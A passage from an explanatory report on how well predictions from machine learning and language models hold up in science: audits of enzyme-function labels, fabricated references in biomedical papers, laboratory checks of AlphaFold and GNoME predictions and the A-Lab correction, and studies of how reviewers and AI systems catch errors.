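Three successes out of three are weaker evidence than they may sound. Even if only 37% of the predictions were right, three picked at random would all succeed about one time in 20. The model's good results on its standard test set were not very informative either, because it contained proteins whose functions people already knew. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that two other recent models scored anywhere from 10% to 80%, depending on the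 proteins tested.

De Crécy-Lagard happened to know one of the three proteins, YciO, well. The model had assigned it the function of TsaC, a related enzyme that carries out the first step in chemically modifying transfer RNA, the molecule that brings amino acids to a growing protein. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) reports that de Crécy-Lagard had studied both genes more than a decade earlier. *E. coli* can't live without the gene for TsaC, even when the cell makes extra YciO, so YciO can't be doing the same job.

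The test-tube result may have been correct. YciO did make the expected product, but at 0.14 nanomolar per minute, while TsaC made it at 2,800 under similar conditions, 20,000 times as fast. YciO and TsaC probably descend from a common ancestor, and YciO may have kept a trace of that ancestor's activity. As with SIRT5, the test-tube reaction was poor evidence of what the protein does in a living cell.

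This led de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues to check all 453 predictions one by one:

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Function already in UniProt | 136 | 30.0% |
| Correct, but vaguer than the UniProt entry | 27 | 6.0% |
| Missing from UniProt, but supported by publications | 3 | 0.7% |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 | 9.3% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26.3% |
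| Implausible repeats of the same function | 126 | 27.8% |

(An earlier preprint, which Thomas describes, gave 135 predictions already in UniProt and 148 repeats.)

By this count 36.6% of the predictions were correct, but almost none of those were new. Of the 136 functions already in UniProt, 121 had the identical EC number, and 87% of those were in the version that supplied the training data. Of the 290 predictions not already in UniProt, 245 were wrong and three were right.

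Some of the wrong predictions contradicted basic biology. The model labelled YjhQ as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It gave YrhB the function of another enzyme, QueD, although bacteria without a working *queD* gene lack that activity.

An individual repeat is less clearly an error, because several proteins can share an EC number. *E. coli* has 29 histidine kinases, for example. But the model also labeled 12 other proteins as histidine kinases, though none resembles one and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the model defaulted to labels that were common in its training data. A stricter auditor might count all 126 repeats as unproven, which would reduce the share of wrong predictions from 54% to 26%.

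The developers had tested three of the proteins in the laboratory, but only the prediction for YgfF was ultimately confirmed. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues classified the prediction for YciO as wrong and the one for YjdM as uncertain. YjdM breaks down the predicted compound in a test tube, but in most other bacteria its gene isn't near the genes that deal with such compounds.

This kind of audit takes a lot of skilled work. The team searched five biological databases and the literature for each protein. To distinguish YciO from TsaC, they also compared 54,820 related sequences, the neighbouring genes in many bacteria, and the crystal structures. If each check took an hour, one curator would need about seven 40-hour weeks to check the 290 predictions that weren't already in UniProt, and many checks must have taken longer than that hour.

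Software may be able to do some of this work. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues used a method that estimates how much each amino acid influenced a prediction. In correct predictions, a few positions had much more influence than the rest, often ones known to matter for the reaction, while in wrong predictions the influence was nearly even along the whole sequence. This difference could help curators decide which predictions to distrust, but nobody has yet shown how well it would filter new ones.

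The developers don't appear to have published a reply, and there is no sign of a correction to the 2023 paper. According to Thomas, the paper had 22,000 views by June 2025, and the preprint criticising it attracted far less attention. A researcher who finds the paper before the preprint could easily take all three laboratory results as confirmation.

### Fabricated references

Checking whether a cited paper exists is much easier than checking what an enzyme does, so audits of references can cover millions of papers. They look for fabricated references, which cite publications that don't exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 language models in which between 14% and 95% of the references they generated were hallucinated. It distinguishes invented papers from real papers cited with wrong details, such as the wrong year or authors. The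 large audits count only invented papers.

Even careful users can miss fabricated references. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references himself. A journal editor still found one that didn't exist.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) audited 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed number identifying the cited article. Software compared the title in each of these references with the title on record under that number. It set aside mismatches caused by formatting, partly with a language model, and searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, two other large indexes and Google Scholar. A reference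 counted as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

False alarms were the main difficulty. If the software had wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues reported. Three people who reviewed 500 results without knowing the software's verdicts estimated its precision at 91%. That implies about 360 false alarms, or fewer than four per million references checked. The reviewers agreed only moderately, so the 91% is somewhat uncertain.

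The 4,046 references came from 2,810 papers, and the share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

That is about a tenfold increase. The widely reported "12-fold" rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

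Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many fabricated references their audit missed, and the number could be large. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference gave another article's number. The 23% of references without a PubMed number were mostly websites, books and reports, but references to invented papers would also tend to fall in this group.

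Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by searching for titles instead of numbers. They examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. A first search matched 95.1% of the references to real publications. After they filtered out non-academic sources and reread badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they searched for those in Google Scholar.

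Some references had failed to match before anyone used a chatbot, because of garbled titles or obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't call any individual reference fabricated. They took the unmatched rate up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess above it:

| Repository | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
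| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 in these four repositories, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The baseline corrects for false alarms only if their rate stayed the same after 2022. If authors began to cite more reports or websites that the indexes don't cover, for instance, those citations would account for some of the excess.

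The two audits give very different rates for PubMed Central. In late 2025 Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With around 39 references checked per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about one twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August. The lower figure is best treated as a minimum because the method couldn't examine some references. The higher figure depends on the baseline having stayed the same. Both audits show rates rising, with the steepest rise starting around mid-2024.

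Language models are the most likely cause of most of the increase. arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-written text also had more excess unmatched references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. The delay until 2024 is also consistent with this explanation, since a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Topaz stresses that his audit didn't establish the cause, and that paper mills, which sell fake papers, probably contribute.

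Moderation and peer review remove only a small share of suspect references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and 85.3% of those references remained.

Corrections after publication are rarer still. Journals had corrected or retracted only about 45 (1.6%) of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged, none of them because of the references, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*. Many of the papers were only a few months old, and their editors may not have known about the problem.

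Fabricated references can spread much as wrong annotations do. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number that match no real publication. Their method accepts a title as real if several papers have cited it consistently, so the audit would undercount the most widely copied fabrications.

A fabricated reference is good evidence that the authors didn't open that source and that no reviewer or editor caught the mistake. It is much weaker evidence that the paper's findings are wrong, since citing an invented study in the introduction to a clinical trial doesn't change the trial's measurements. Most of the affected papers (2,564 of 2,810) had only one or two fabricated references. In the worst case that Topaz describes to 林, 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. That paper deserves far more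 suspicion, because authors who invent most of their sources may have invented data too.

Review articles are more vulnerable to fabricated references because the studies they cite are their evidence. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, though, so the rate per reference may be no higher. The affected papers included 79 systematic reviews, the kind that doctors use to write treatment guidelines. The researchers didn't trace any effect on patients.

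A reference list without fabrications isn't strong evidence of quality either. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite a real paper for something it doesn't say than cite one that doesn't exist. Software can confirm that a paper exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

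## Laboratory tests of stored predictions

A reader can check whether a cited paper supports a claim, but the paper itself may be wrong. For most claims about proteins and materials, the strongest check is a new experiment, because its outcome doesn't depend on the database, the literature or the model behind the claim.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that further analysis of old data can't replace a new measurement. They gave two AI agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Both agents succeeded using defensible statistical choices. The first reported that people with an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in their blood scored 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire. The second reported practically no difference.

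These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's margin of error, in the same units, ran from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. Neither analysis could show whether taking vitamin D changes mood, but a trial that gives it to randomly chosen people could.

An experiment rules out a wrong explanation only if that explanation predicts a different outcome. The early test of the *E. coli* enzyme AllA didn't meet this condition, so the wrong label remained.

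### What one test takes

The materials for testing an enzyme for a particular reaction can be cheap. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested dozens of enzymes in one screen. They ordered synthetic genes of up to 1,740 bases. At a fairly typical commercial price of ten cents a base, each would cost at most about $170. Bacteria produced each protein in three one-millilitre cultures. Testing a protein on six substances, in triplicate for each culture, took 54 half-hour reactions with a total volume of about one millilitre. The skilled work was deciding which substances to try and what a negative result meant.

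Measuring a protein's structure costs far more. RCSB PDB, the US branch of the Protein Data Bank, has long put the average at about $100,000. At that price, measuring all 200 million proteins in the AlphaFold database would cost $20 trillion. The predictions can make measurement easier, though. X-ray crystallography loses part of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and researchers can often recover it using a similar model. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold predictions have worked even where every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

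The best-known figures for materials come from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its developers reported that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 compounds. That is about nine recipes and ten hours of laboratory time per compound, but working out what the robots had actually made took much longer.

### An enzyme class with mostly wrong labels

Rembeza and Engqvist studied the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15, whose members use oxygen to oxidise small acids such as lactate, releasing hydrogen peroxide. They chose this class because it was of medium size and easy to test. BRENDA, an enzyme database that imports its predicted labels from UniProt, listed 1,058 different sequences in the class. Only 17 had experimental support, and 14 of those came from organisms such as plants and animals, although over 90% of the class was bacterial.

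To choose sequences for testing, the researchers used software that grouped them by similarity. In each group, it repeatedly picked the sequence that added the most new variation, until the chosen sequences covered 85% of the group's variation. The resulting 122 sequences represented the class widely but were not a random sample. Bacteria produced 65 of them (53%) in soluble form, and the researchers could test only those.

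Every known member of the class contains a particular domain, a section of protein that software can recognise from its sequence. The results depended heavily on whether a protein had it:

| | In the class | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the usual domain | 230 | 24 | 14 active, 10 inactive |
| Without it | 828 | 41 | None behaved like a known member |

Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the class had the wrong label. That figure is the share of sequences that lack the usual domain (828 of 1,058), not the share of proteins that failed the laboratory test. They treated a missing domain as a sign of a wrong label because of the laboratory results.

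That step seems sound. If the 41 proteins were a random sample, the absence of any genuine member would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 7% of the 828 were genuine. Even then, 73% of the class would have the wrong label. This calculation may somewhat overstate the mislabelling, since a protein could be inactive simply because it folded badly in the test bacteria. But bad folding can't explain why six of the 41 proteins acted only on a substance called L-2-hydroxyglutarate, or why three others clearly acted on substances outside the original set.

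The true share may be higher than 78%, since ten of the 24 tested proteins with the usual domain were also inactive. If the same proportion of all 230 proteins with that domain were mislabeled, almost nine in ten labels in the class would be wrong. Eight of the ten inactive proteins lacked at least one of the seven amino acids that the reaction normally needs.

The experiments also showed that a positive result can mislead. The main test used a dye that reacts to hydrogen peroxide, and it was so sensitive that it detected a trace of oxidase activity in four dehydrogenases. These enzymes worked 50 to 100 times faster when they could pass electrons to a different dye instead of to oxygen. An early study had similarly mistaken an L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase for an oxidase, and Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that many of the wrong labels started with that study.

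By 2019 the class had grown from 1,058 to 1,659 sequences, while the number with the usual domain had fallen by 11. All the net growth therefore came from sequences that probably didn't belong, which raised the estimated share of wrong labels to 87%. Papers had already described the right activity for relatives of all four dehydrogenases the researchers studied in detail, but only one of those papers had led to a corrected entry.

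The 78% applies only to this class. Across BRENDA, Rembeza and Engqvist found that about 18% of sequences were less than 25% identical to the nearest tested enzyme in their class. For lipases, which manufacturers use in detergents, the share was 55%, even though researchers had characterised 141 lipases. Such low similarity makes their labels suspect, but nobody tested these sequences in the laboratory.

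### AlphaFold structures and measured ones

A structure prediction is easier to score than an enzyme label, because researchers can compare it with a measured structure atom by atom. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions directly with X-ray data. For each of 102 crystals, they computed an electron density map without using the published structure. The published structures fitted these maps well, with an average correlation of 0.86. AlphaFold's predictions averaged 0.56, or 0.67 after software adjusted their shape to remove large-scale distortions.

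Some disagreement is unavoidable because proteins flex and can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystals. The table gives distances in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. The confidence score is pLDDT, which AlphaFold assigns to each position in the chain on a scale from 0 to 100.

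| | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Confidence 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Confidence 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score clearly separates more accurate positions from less accurate ones, but a high score does not guarantee accuracy. Even in the top band, one position in ten has a large error.

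Part of that 10% reflects how the errors were measured rather than a fault in pLDDT. pLDDT estimates whether each atom is at the right distance from its neighbours, but researchers measured the errors in the table after overlaying whole chains. If AlphaFold predicts two halves of a protein correctly but gets the angle between them wrong, many atoms will be several ångströms out of place even though a high pLDDT is correct for them. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate of error in these relative positions, and a user who looks only at pLDDT will miss the problem.

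Side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the main chain, do much of a protein's binding and reacting, so errors in them matter more to anyone studying its chemistry. Where AlphaFold's confidence was at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and the X-ray data clearly contradicted 7%. In comparisons between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that researchers had thought important enough to discuss in their papers, getting 53 of 733 clearly wrong.

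AlphaFold gave 86% of the positions in this sample a confidence score above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. The error rates for each confidence band are therefore a better guide to the database's accuracy than the sample's overall averages.

Tests on well-known proteins can make predictions look more accurate than they generally are. *Plato-Bio* (2026) compared predictions for myoglobin and two parts of haemoglobin with measured structures and found average differences of 0.27 to 0.52 Å. But biologists have measured these proteins repeatedly since the 1950s, so AlphaFold had many examples to learn from. The predictions' average confidence scores were all between 97.5 and 98.3, too narrow a range to test whether lower scores are accurate.

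Scores from different versions of AlphaFold aren't directly comparable. In *The three-dimensional structure prediction of human bitter taste receptor*, AlphaFold3 gave lower scores than AlphaFold2 for 25 taste receptors, but its predictions were closer to the measured structure where one was available. A database that kept its old score cutoff after switching versions could throw away its better predictions.

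### Errors that a high score can hide

AlphaFold3 also predicts where other molecules attach to a protein, but less reliably. *AlphaFold3 versus experimental structures* (2024) examined G protein-coupled receptors, a family of cell-membrane proteins that many drugs act on. Mo reports 74 structures. AlphaFold3 predicted the receptors' overall shape better than AlphaFold2 had, but it often misplaced the bound molecule, particularly when that was an ion, a peptide or another protein.

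Such predictions are already in a shared database. *GPCRdb in 2025* lists 1,003 known pairs of a human receptor and a natural molecule that binds to it. Only 84 (8%) have a measured structure, so the database added 552 predicted structures, filtered for quality. A biologist who opens one of these entries will usually want to know how the molecule sits in the receptor, which is the detail AlphaFold3 gets wrong most often.

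*Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs*, a 2026 preprint, tested AlphaFold3 and three similar models on proteins that switch between active and inactive shapes. The models often put the drug in the right place but predicted the wrong shape for the parts that show whether the protein is active. All four also performed poorly on molecules that bind outside the main pocket.

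In one successful test, AlphaFold3 placed a newly found drug candidate within 2.7 Å of its measured position in the receptor GPR139, according to *Ultra-large virtual screening unveils potent agonists of the neuromodulatory orphan receptor GPR139*. An older docking program did about as well, coming within 2.9 Å. However, AlphaFold3's training data had included structures of this receptor, so the result provides little evidence of its accuracy on receptors whose structures nobody has measured.

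Mutations are another weak point. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested whether AlphaFold3 could predict how much a mutation deforms a protein. Keeping only structures with confidence scores of 90 or more didn't improve the predictions. A high score can be justified for a protein's general shape even if the prediction misses the small change that a mutation causes.

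Even an accurate model of a drug in a protein's binding pocket may not show what the drug does. Kemp, Kean and Medvedev (2026), in *Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement*, used AlphaFold3 to predict how seladelpar, a liver drug, would bind to eight receptors related to its known target. They simulated the motion of each drug-receptor pair and tested the three most promising receptors in living cells. None of the three responded to the drug, although it had stayed in place in the simulations.

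This rules out strong effects better than weak ones. Seladelpar acts weakly on two other receptors, reaching half its full effect on them at 1,640 and 3,530 nanomolar. The highest concentration in the new tests was 1,024 nanomolar, so Kemp and colleagues could have missed an equally weak effect.

### Turning a score into a probability

*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) shows why a confidence score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right for a predicted complex of two or more bound proteins. Many users read the score that way. AlphaFold gives each predicted complex a score between 0 and 1, called ipTM. Researchers judge the prediction with another measure, DockQ, which compares the predicted contact surface with a measured one. A DockQ of at least 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium quality and 0.80 as high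 quality.

A single ipTM score can't be the probability of meeting three different quality standards. Of 100 predictions that score about 0.8, for example, 90 might be acceptable, 60 of at least medium quality and 20 of high quality. Sagadinov and colleagues therefore fitted a separate curve for each standard, using complexes with measured structures. Each curve converts a score into the share of predictions that met the standard. A higher score never gives a lower probability, so the predictions stay in the same order, apart from ties. On two large test sets, the probabilities closely matched the share of predictions that met each standard.

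A curve fitted to one kind of complex may not work for another. When Sagadinov and colleagues applied the curves for general complexes to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database, the curves did worse at the two lower standards than reading the raw score as a probability. Fitting new curves to some of the 304 solved most of the problem. About 30 measured complexes were enough to bring predicted success rates closer to actual ones, on average, at those two standards, and fewer were enough at the highest one.

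Thirty new structures would cost about $3 million at RCSB PDB's average price, which is very little if they let researchers interpret the scores of many thousands of predictions. But the structures need to resemble those predictions, and researchers have tended to measure the complexes that were easiest to work with.

The 304 complexes were all pairs that do bind, because DockQ needs a measured complex for comparison. The calibration left out the 250 non-interacting pairs in the original benchmark, so its probabilities apply only to proteins already known to bind each other, and more structures of this kind wouldn't change that. For two proteins picked from a database, the chance of a correct complex may be much lower.

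### Predicted crystals and a robotic laboratory

Predicted crystals also raise the question of whether anyone can make them. GNoME's developers trained a model to estimate the energy of candidate crystals, checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations, and used the results to train the model further. They listed 381,000 crystals as stable, meaning that each one's calculated energy was low enough that it shouldn't break down into other known compounds.

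The A-Lab paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2023, at the same time as the GNoME paper. The lab's developers chose 58 target compounds using calculations from the Materials Project and Google DeepMind. Robots mixed and heated powders, then took an X-ray pattern of each product. Software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target, and if the target made up less than half of the product, the system could try another recipe. The paper reported 41 successes (71%) and called the compounds novel.

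Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them impractical. Cheetham and Seshadri also argued that the entries should be called proposed compounds, not materials, until someone had shown a use for them.

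Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the 736 crystals that other laboratories had made. This is decent evidence that GNoME can identify real compounds, but weaker evidence about the rest of the list, because chemists mostly make compounds they expect to be able to make.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined 43 A-Lab products, two more than the headline count of 41, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One reason was that the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The other was that the predictions assigned each element its own fixed positions, whereas in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, which is called disorder. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered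 compounds.

A database should record these outcomes differently, because they mean different things for the prediction:

| Outcome | What it means for the prediction | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The target didn't form | Not much, since another recipe might work | Try more recipes |
| Software mistook another compound for the target | The prediction remains unconfirmed, although the record shows a success | Have an expert reread the X-ray pattern or take a different measurement |
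| The target formed, but chemists already knew it | The prediction was right but not new | Search the literature, including for disordered versions |

A-Lab's developers attributed 11 of the 17 original failures to reactions that were too slow, so those failures aren't evidence against the predicted crystals. Records of failed attempts are also worth keeping. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, describes a model trained on old synthesis records, including failures. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists.

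In response to the criticism, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, said that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully than the software, and that the project had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. More than two years after the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, acknowledging the concerns about both identification and novelty. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

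According to an online summary, *Author Correction: An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, a manual reanalysis confirmed the system's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. According to the same summary, "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

Thirty-six compounds would be 62% of the original 58 targets, still a respectable result for a machine working mostly alone. The correction largely accepts the criticism about novelty. Some disagreement about structure seems to remain, because Leeman and colleagues thought that most of the products were disordered, while the reanalysis supports the original identifications. Disorder can be hard to judge from a powder X-ray pattern, particularly when the elements that might share positions scatter X-rays almost equally.

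### How much automated laboratories add

A-Lab's developers built it to help experiments catch up with computer screening, and *A-Lab* (Recatala Gomez, 2026) describes its current use for battery materials. Published rates for 2025 and 2026 are scarce, so the most useful benchmark remains the 2023 run, which made 36 compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 490 years of continuous work to make all 381,000 GNoME crystals, and ten would need about 49 years. Many of the crystals would also require equipment or elements that A-Lab doesn't handle.

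Enzyme screens are also small compared with the number of stored predictions. If a laboratory could repeat Rembeza and Engqvist's first screen every week, with 65 usable proteins each time, it would test about 3,400 proteins a year. That is more than the roughly 2,300 entries UniProt adds to its reviewed section each year, but testing the 140.6 million unreviewed entries due to stay in UniProt would still take over 41,000 years. This estimate is optimistic because someone has to know which reaction to test for, and a new enzyme class may need a different test.

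Some measurements can be made in very large numbers. Ding cites a project by Tsuboyama and colleagues that produced about 776,000 reliable measurements of how stable folded proteins are. The method tests a huge mixture of proteins, each attached to genetic material that identifies it. The measurements covered variants of only 479 short protein domains, or about 1,600 variants each. They are excellent for checking predictions about mutations in those domains, but they don't show what any of the proteins does in a cell.

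More measurements also mean more results to interpret. Ding gives the example of an antibody variant that produces no binding signal. The variant may bind weakly, the cells may have made too little of it, or it may have folded badly. Researchers need further measurements to tell which explanation is correct. In a laboratory that plans its own experiments, an equipment fault can also affect later rounds, because each round depends on the results of the one before. Ding therefore proposes linking laboratories so that one can test another's findings, but the network is not yet working.

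Most of the robotic systems Ding describes search for better proteins, electrolytes or other materials, so they add new claims as well as checking old ones. A-Lab made dozens of claims in 17 days, and people then had to reanalyse the X-ray patterns by hand. Until software can read those patterns reliably, a laboratory that makes compounds twice as fast will need roughly twice as much of a crystallographer's time.

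## Experiments on how well people and AI systems find errors

In the copying model, with a fifth of new entries checked, the long-run share of wrong entries nearly doubled when the checks found only half the errors.

Recall and precision measure how well a checker finds errors. Recall is the share of errors that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. A reviewer who flags every sentence in a mostly correct paper has perfect recall but low precision.

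### Planted errors in manuscripts

Measuring recall requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers insert errors into a sound paper and give it to reviewers. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers used five papers old enough that the trainee doctors in the study would not have read them. They put ten errors into each by making it break the reporting guidelines for its type of study.

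In 2008, Schroter and colleagues tested reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they invited 607 reviewers and added nine major errors to each of three reports of real trials. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, a recall of 29–33%.

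Reviewers differed a lot in how many errors they found. The standard deviation was 1.9 errors, but it would be about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in studies of this kind no reviewer found every error and some found none.

Other studies also found low recall. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers of a made-up manuscript didn't notice that its results failed to support its conclusions. This is more worrying than a low count of errors, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may reasonably stop listing others but should still notice that the conclusions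 don't follow.

Reviewers also miss problems that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. Training seems to make little difference, according to *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, which adds that reviewers sometimes ask for inappropriate changes. Planted-error studies can't easily count such false alarms, because an objection to something the researchers didn't plant may concern a real fault in the original paper.

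Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If three reviewers each find 29% of errors and their misses are independent, together they find 64%. But suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting any easy error and an 8% chance of spotting any hard one, and half of the errors are hard. Each reviewer still finds 29% on average, but the three together find only 55%, because they all tend to miss the hard errors.

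Comparing one statement with one paper is easier than judging a whole trial, so database curators probably find more than the about 30% of errors that referees found. The referees' result is still a good reason not to assume that curators find every error.

### Workload and automation bias

Evidence on how workload affects detection is weaker. At the software company that doubled its developers' output, the share of changes that received a comment from a human reviewer roughly halved. The reviewers probably missed more faults as a result, but the records can't show how many, because nobody knew how many faults the changes contained.

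A machine's suggestion can also affect what a reviewer notices. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested for this bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

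| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Each gap reflects both the help radiologists got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. More experienced radiologists were somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right. Wood and colleagues describe a similar result for databases, where more experienced curators were better at finding flaws in definitions that an AI system had written for new vocabulary terms.

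Radiologists and curators work under different conditions, so the percentages won't apply to curators. But a curator who has just approved 50 good suggestions in a row is in much the same position as a radiologist after the first ten images.

### Curators working with a language model

Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues (2026) tested GOFlowLLM, a curator's assistant that uses a language model, on papers about microRNAs, short RNA molecules that silence genes. Curators had added only about 1,400 articles on microRNAs to the Gene Ontology in a decade. To choose a term for a paper, curators follow a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an experiment showed that the microRNA acts on a particular gene. GOFlowLLM puts these questions to a language model, which explains each answer and quotes a supporting passage.

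The system processed 6,996 papers in 58 hours and proposed 2,538 annotations from 1,785 of them. Curators reviewed a random sample of 60 papers with proposals and agreed with the system's chosen term in 52 (87%). Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%. This rate measures precision; since the sample included only papers with proposals, it can't be used to estimate how many suitable papers the system skipped.

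The model's accuracy varied with the term it chose. It was right in 39 of 42 cases when it concluded that a microRNA destabilised the gene's messenger RNA, but in only 5 of 10 when it concluded that the microRNA blocked translation into protein. In most of its mistakes, the model misread a laboratory measurement and chose a term that was too specific, the same kind of overprediction that Schnoes and colleagues found in enzyme names.

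Identifying the silenced gene was sometimes harder. Curators judged the genes correct in 95% of the 60 papers, but in an earlier test the system got them right in only 15 of 20. When it failed, it usually included genes that the paper mentioned but hadn't tested.

The assistant cut the time per paper from about 30 minutes to between five and ten. At that rate, all 1,785 papers would take 150 to 300 hours instead of about 890. Curators saved some of this time by not reading the paper. According to Green and colleagues, the model's reasoning was usually detailed enough for curators to decide without opening it.

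Automation bias could do the most damage here. Some papers gave the full report of a required experiment only in supplementary files, which GOFlowLLM can't read, and a curator who relies on the model's account won't see those files either. If 13% of the 1,785 papers have a wrong proposal, that is about 240 papers. Curators would miss 24 of them if they catch nine in ten, and 120 if they catch half.

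Green and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong proposals curators miss. They could do this by adding known errors to the queue, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the mammograms. The 87% may also be slightly too high, because the curators could see the model's answer and reasoning when they judged it.

The time saving applies to a well-defined part of a curator's job. GOFlowLLM chooses among three of the about 26,000 terms in one branch of the Gene Ontology, and handles papers about a single microRNA. Wood and colleagues found no published examples of AI extracting detailed descriptions of an organism's traits, complex biological processes or well-supported causal links. Curators also have to write instructions for the AI, supply examples and evaluate its output. Evaluation is often the bottleneck, and many organisations that adopt these tools expect productivity to fall for a while.

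### AI systems that review papers alone

Without a flowchart to follow, language models have done badly at finding errors in whole papers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) cites SPOT, a benchmark by Son and colleagues (2025) of 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors (recall), and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched known ones (precision).

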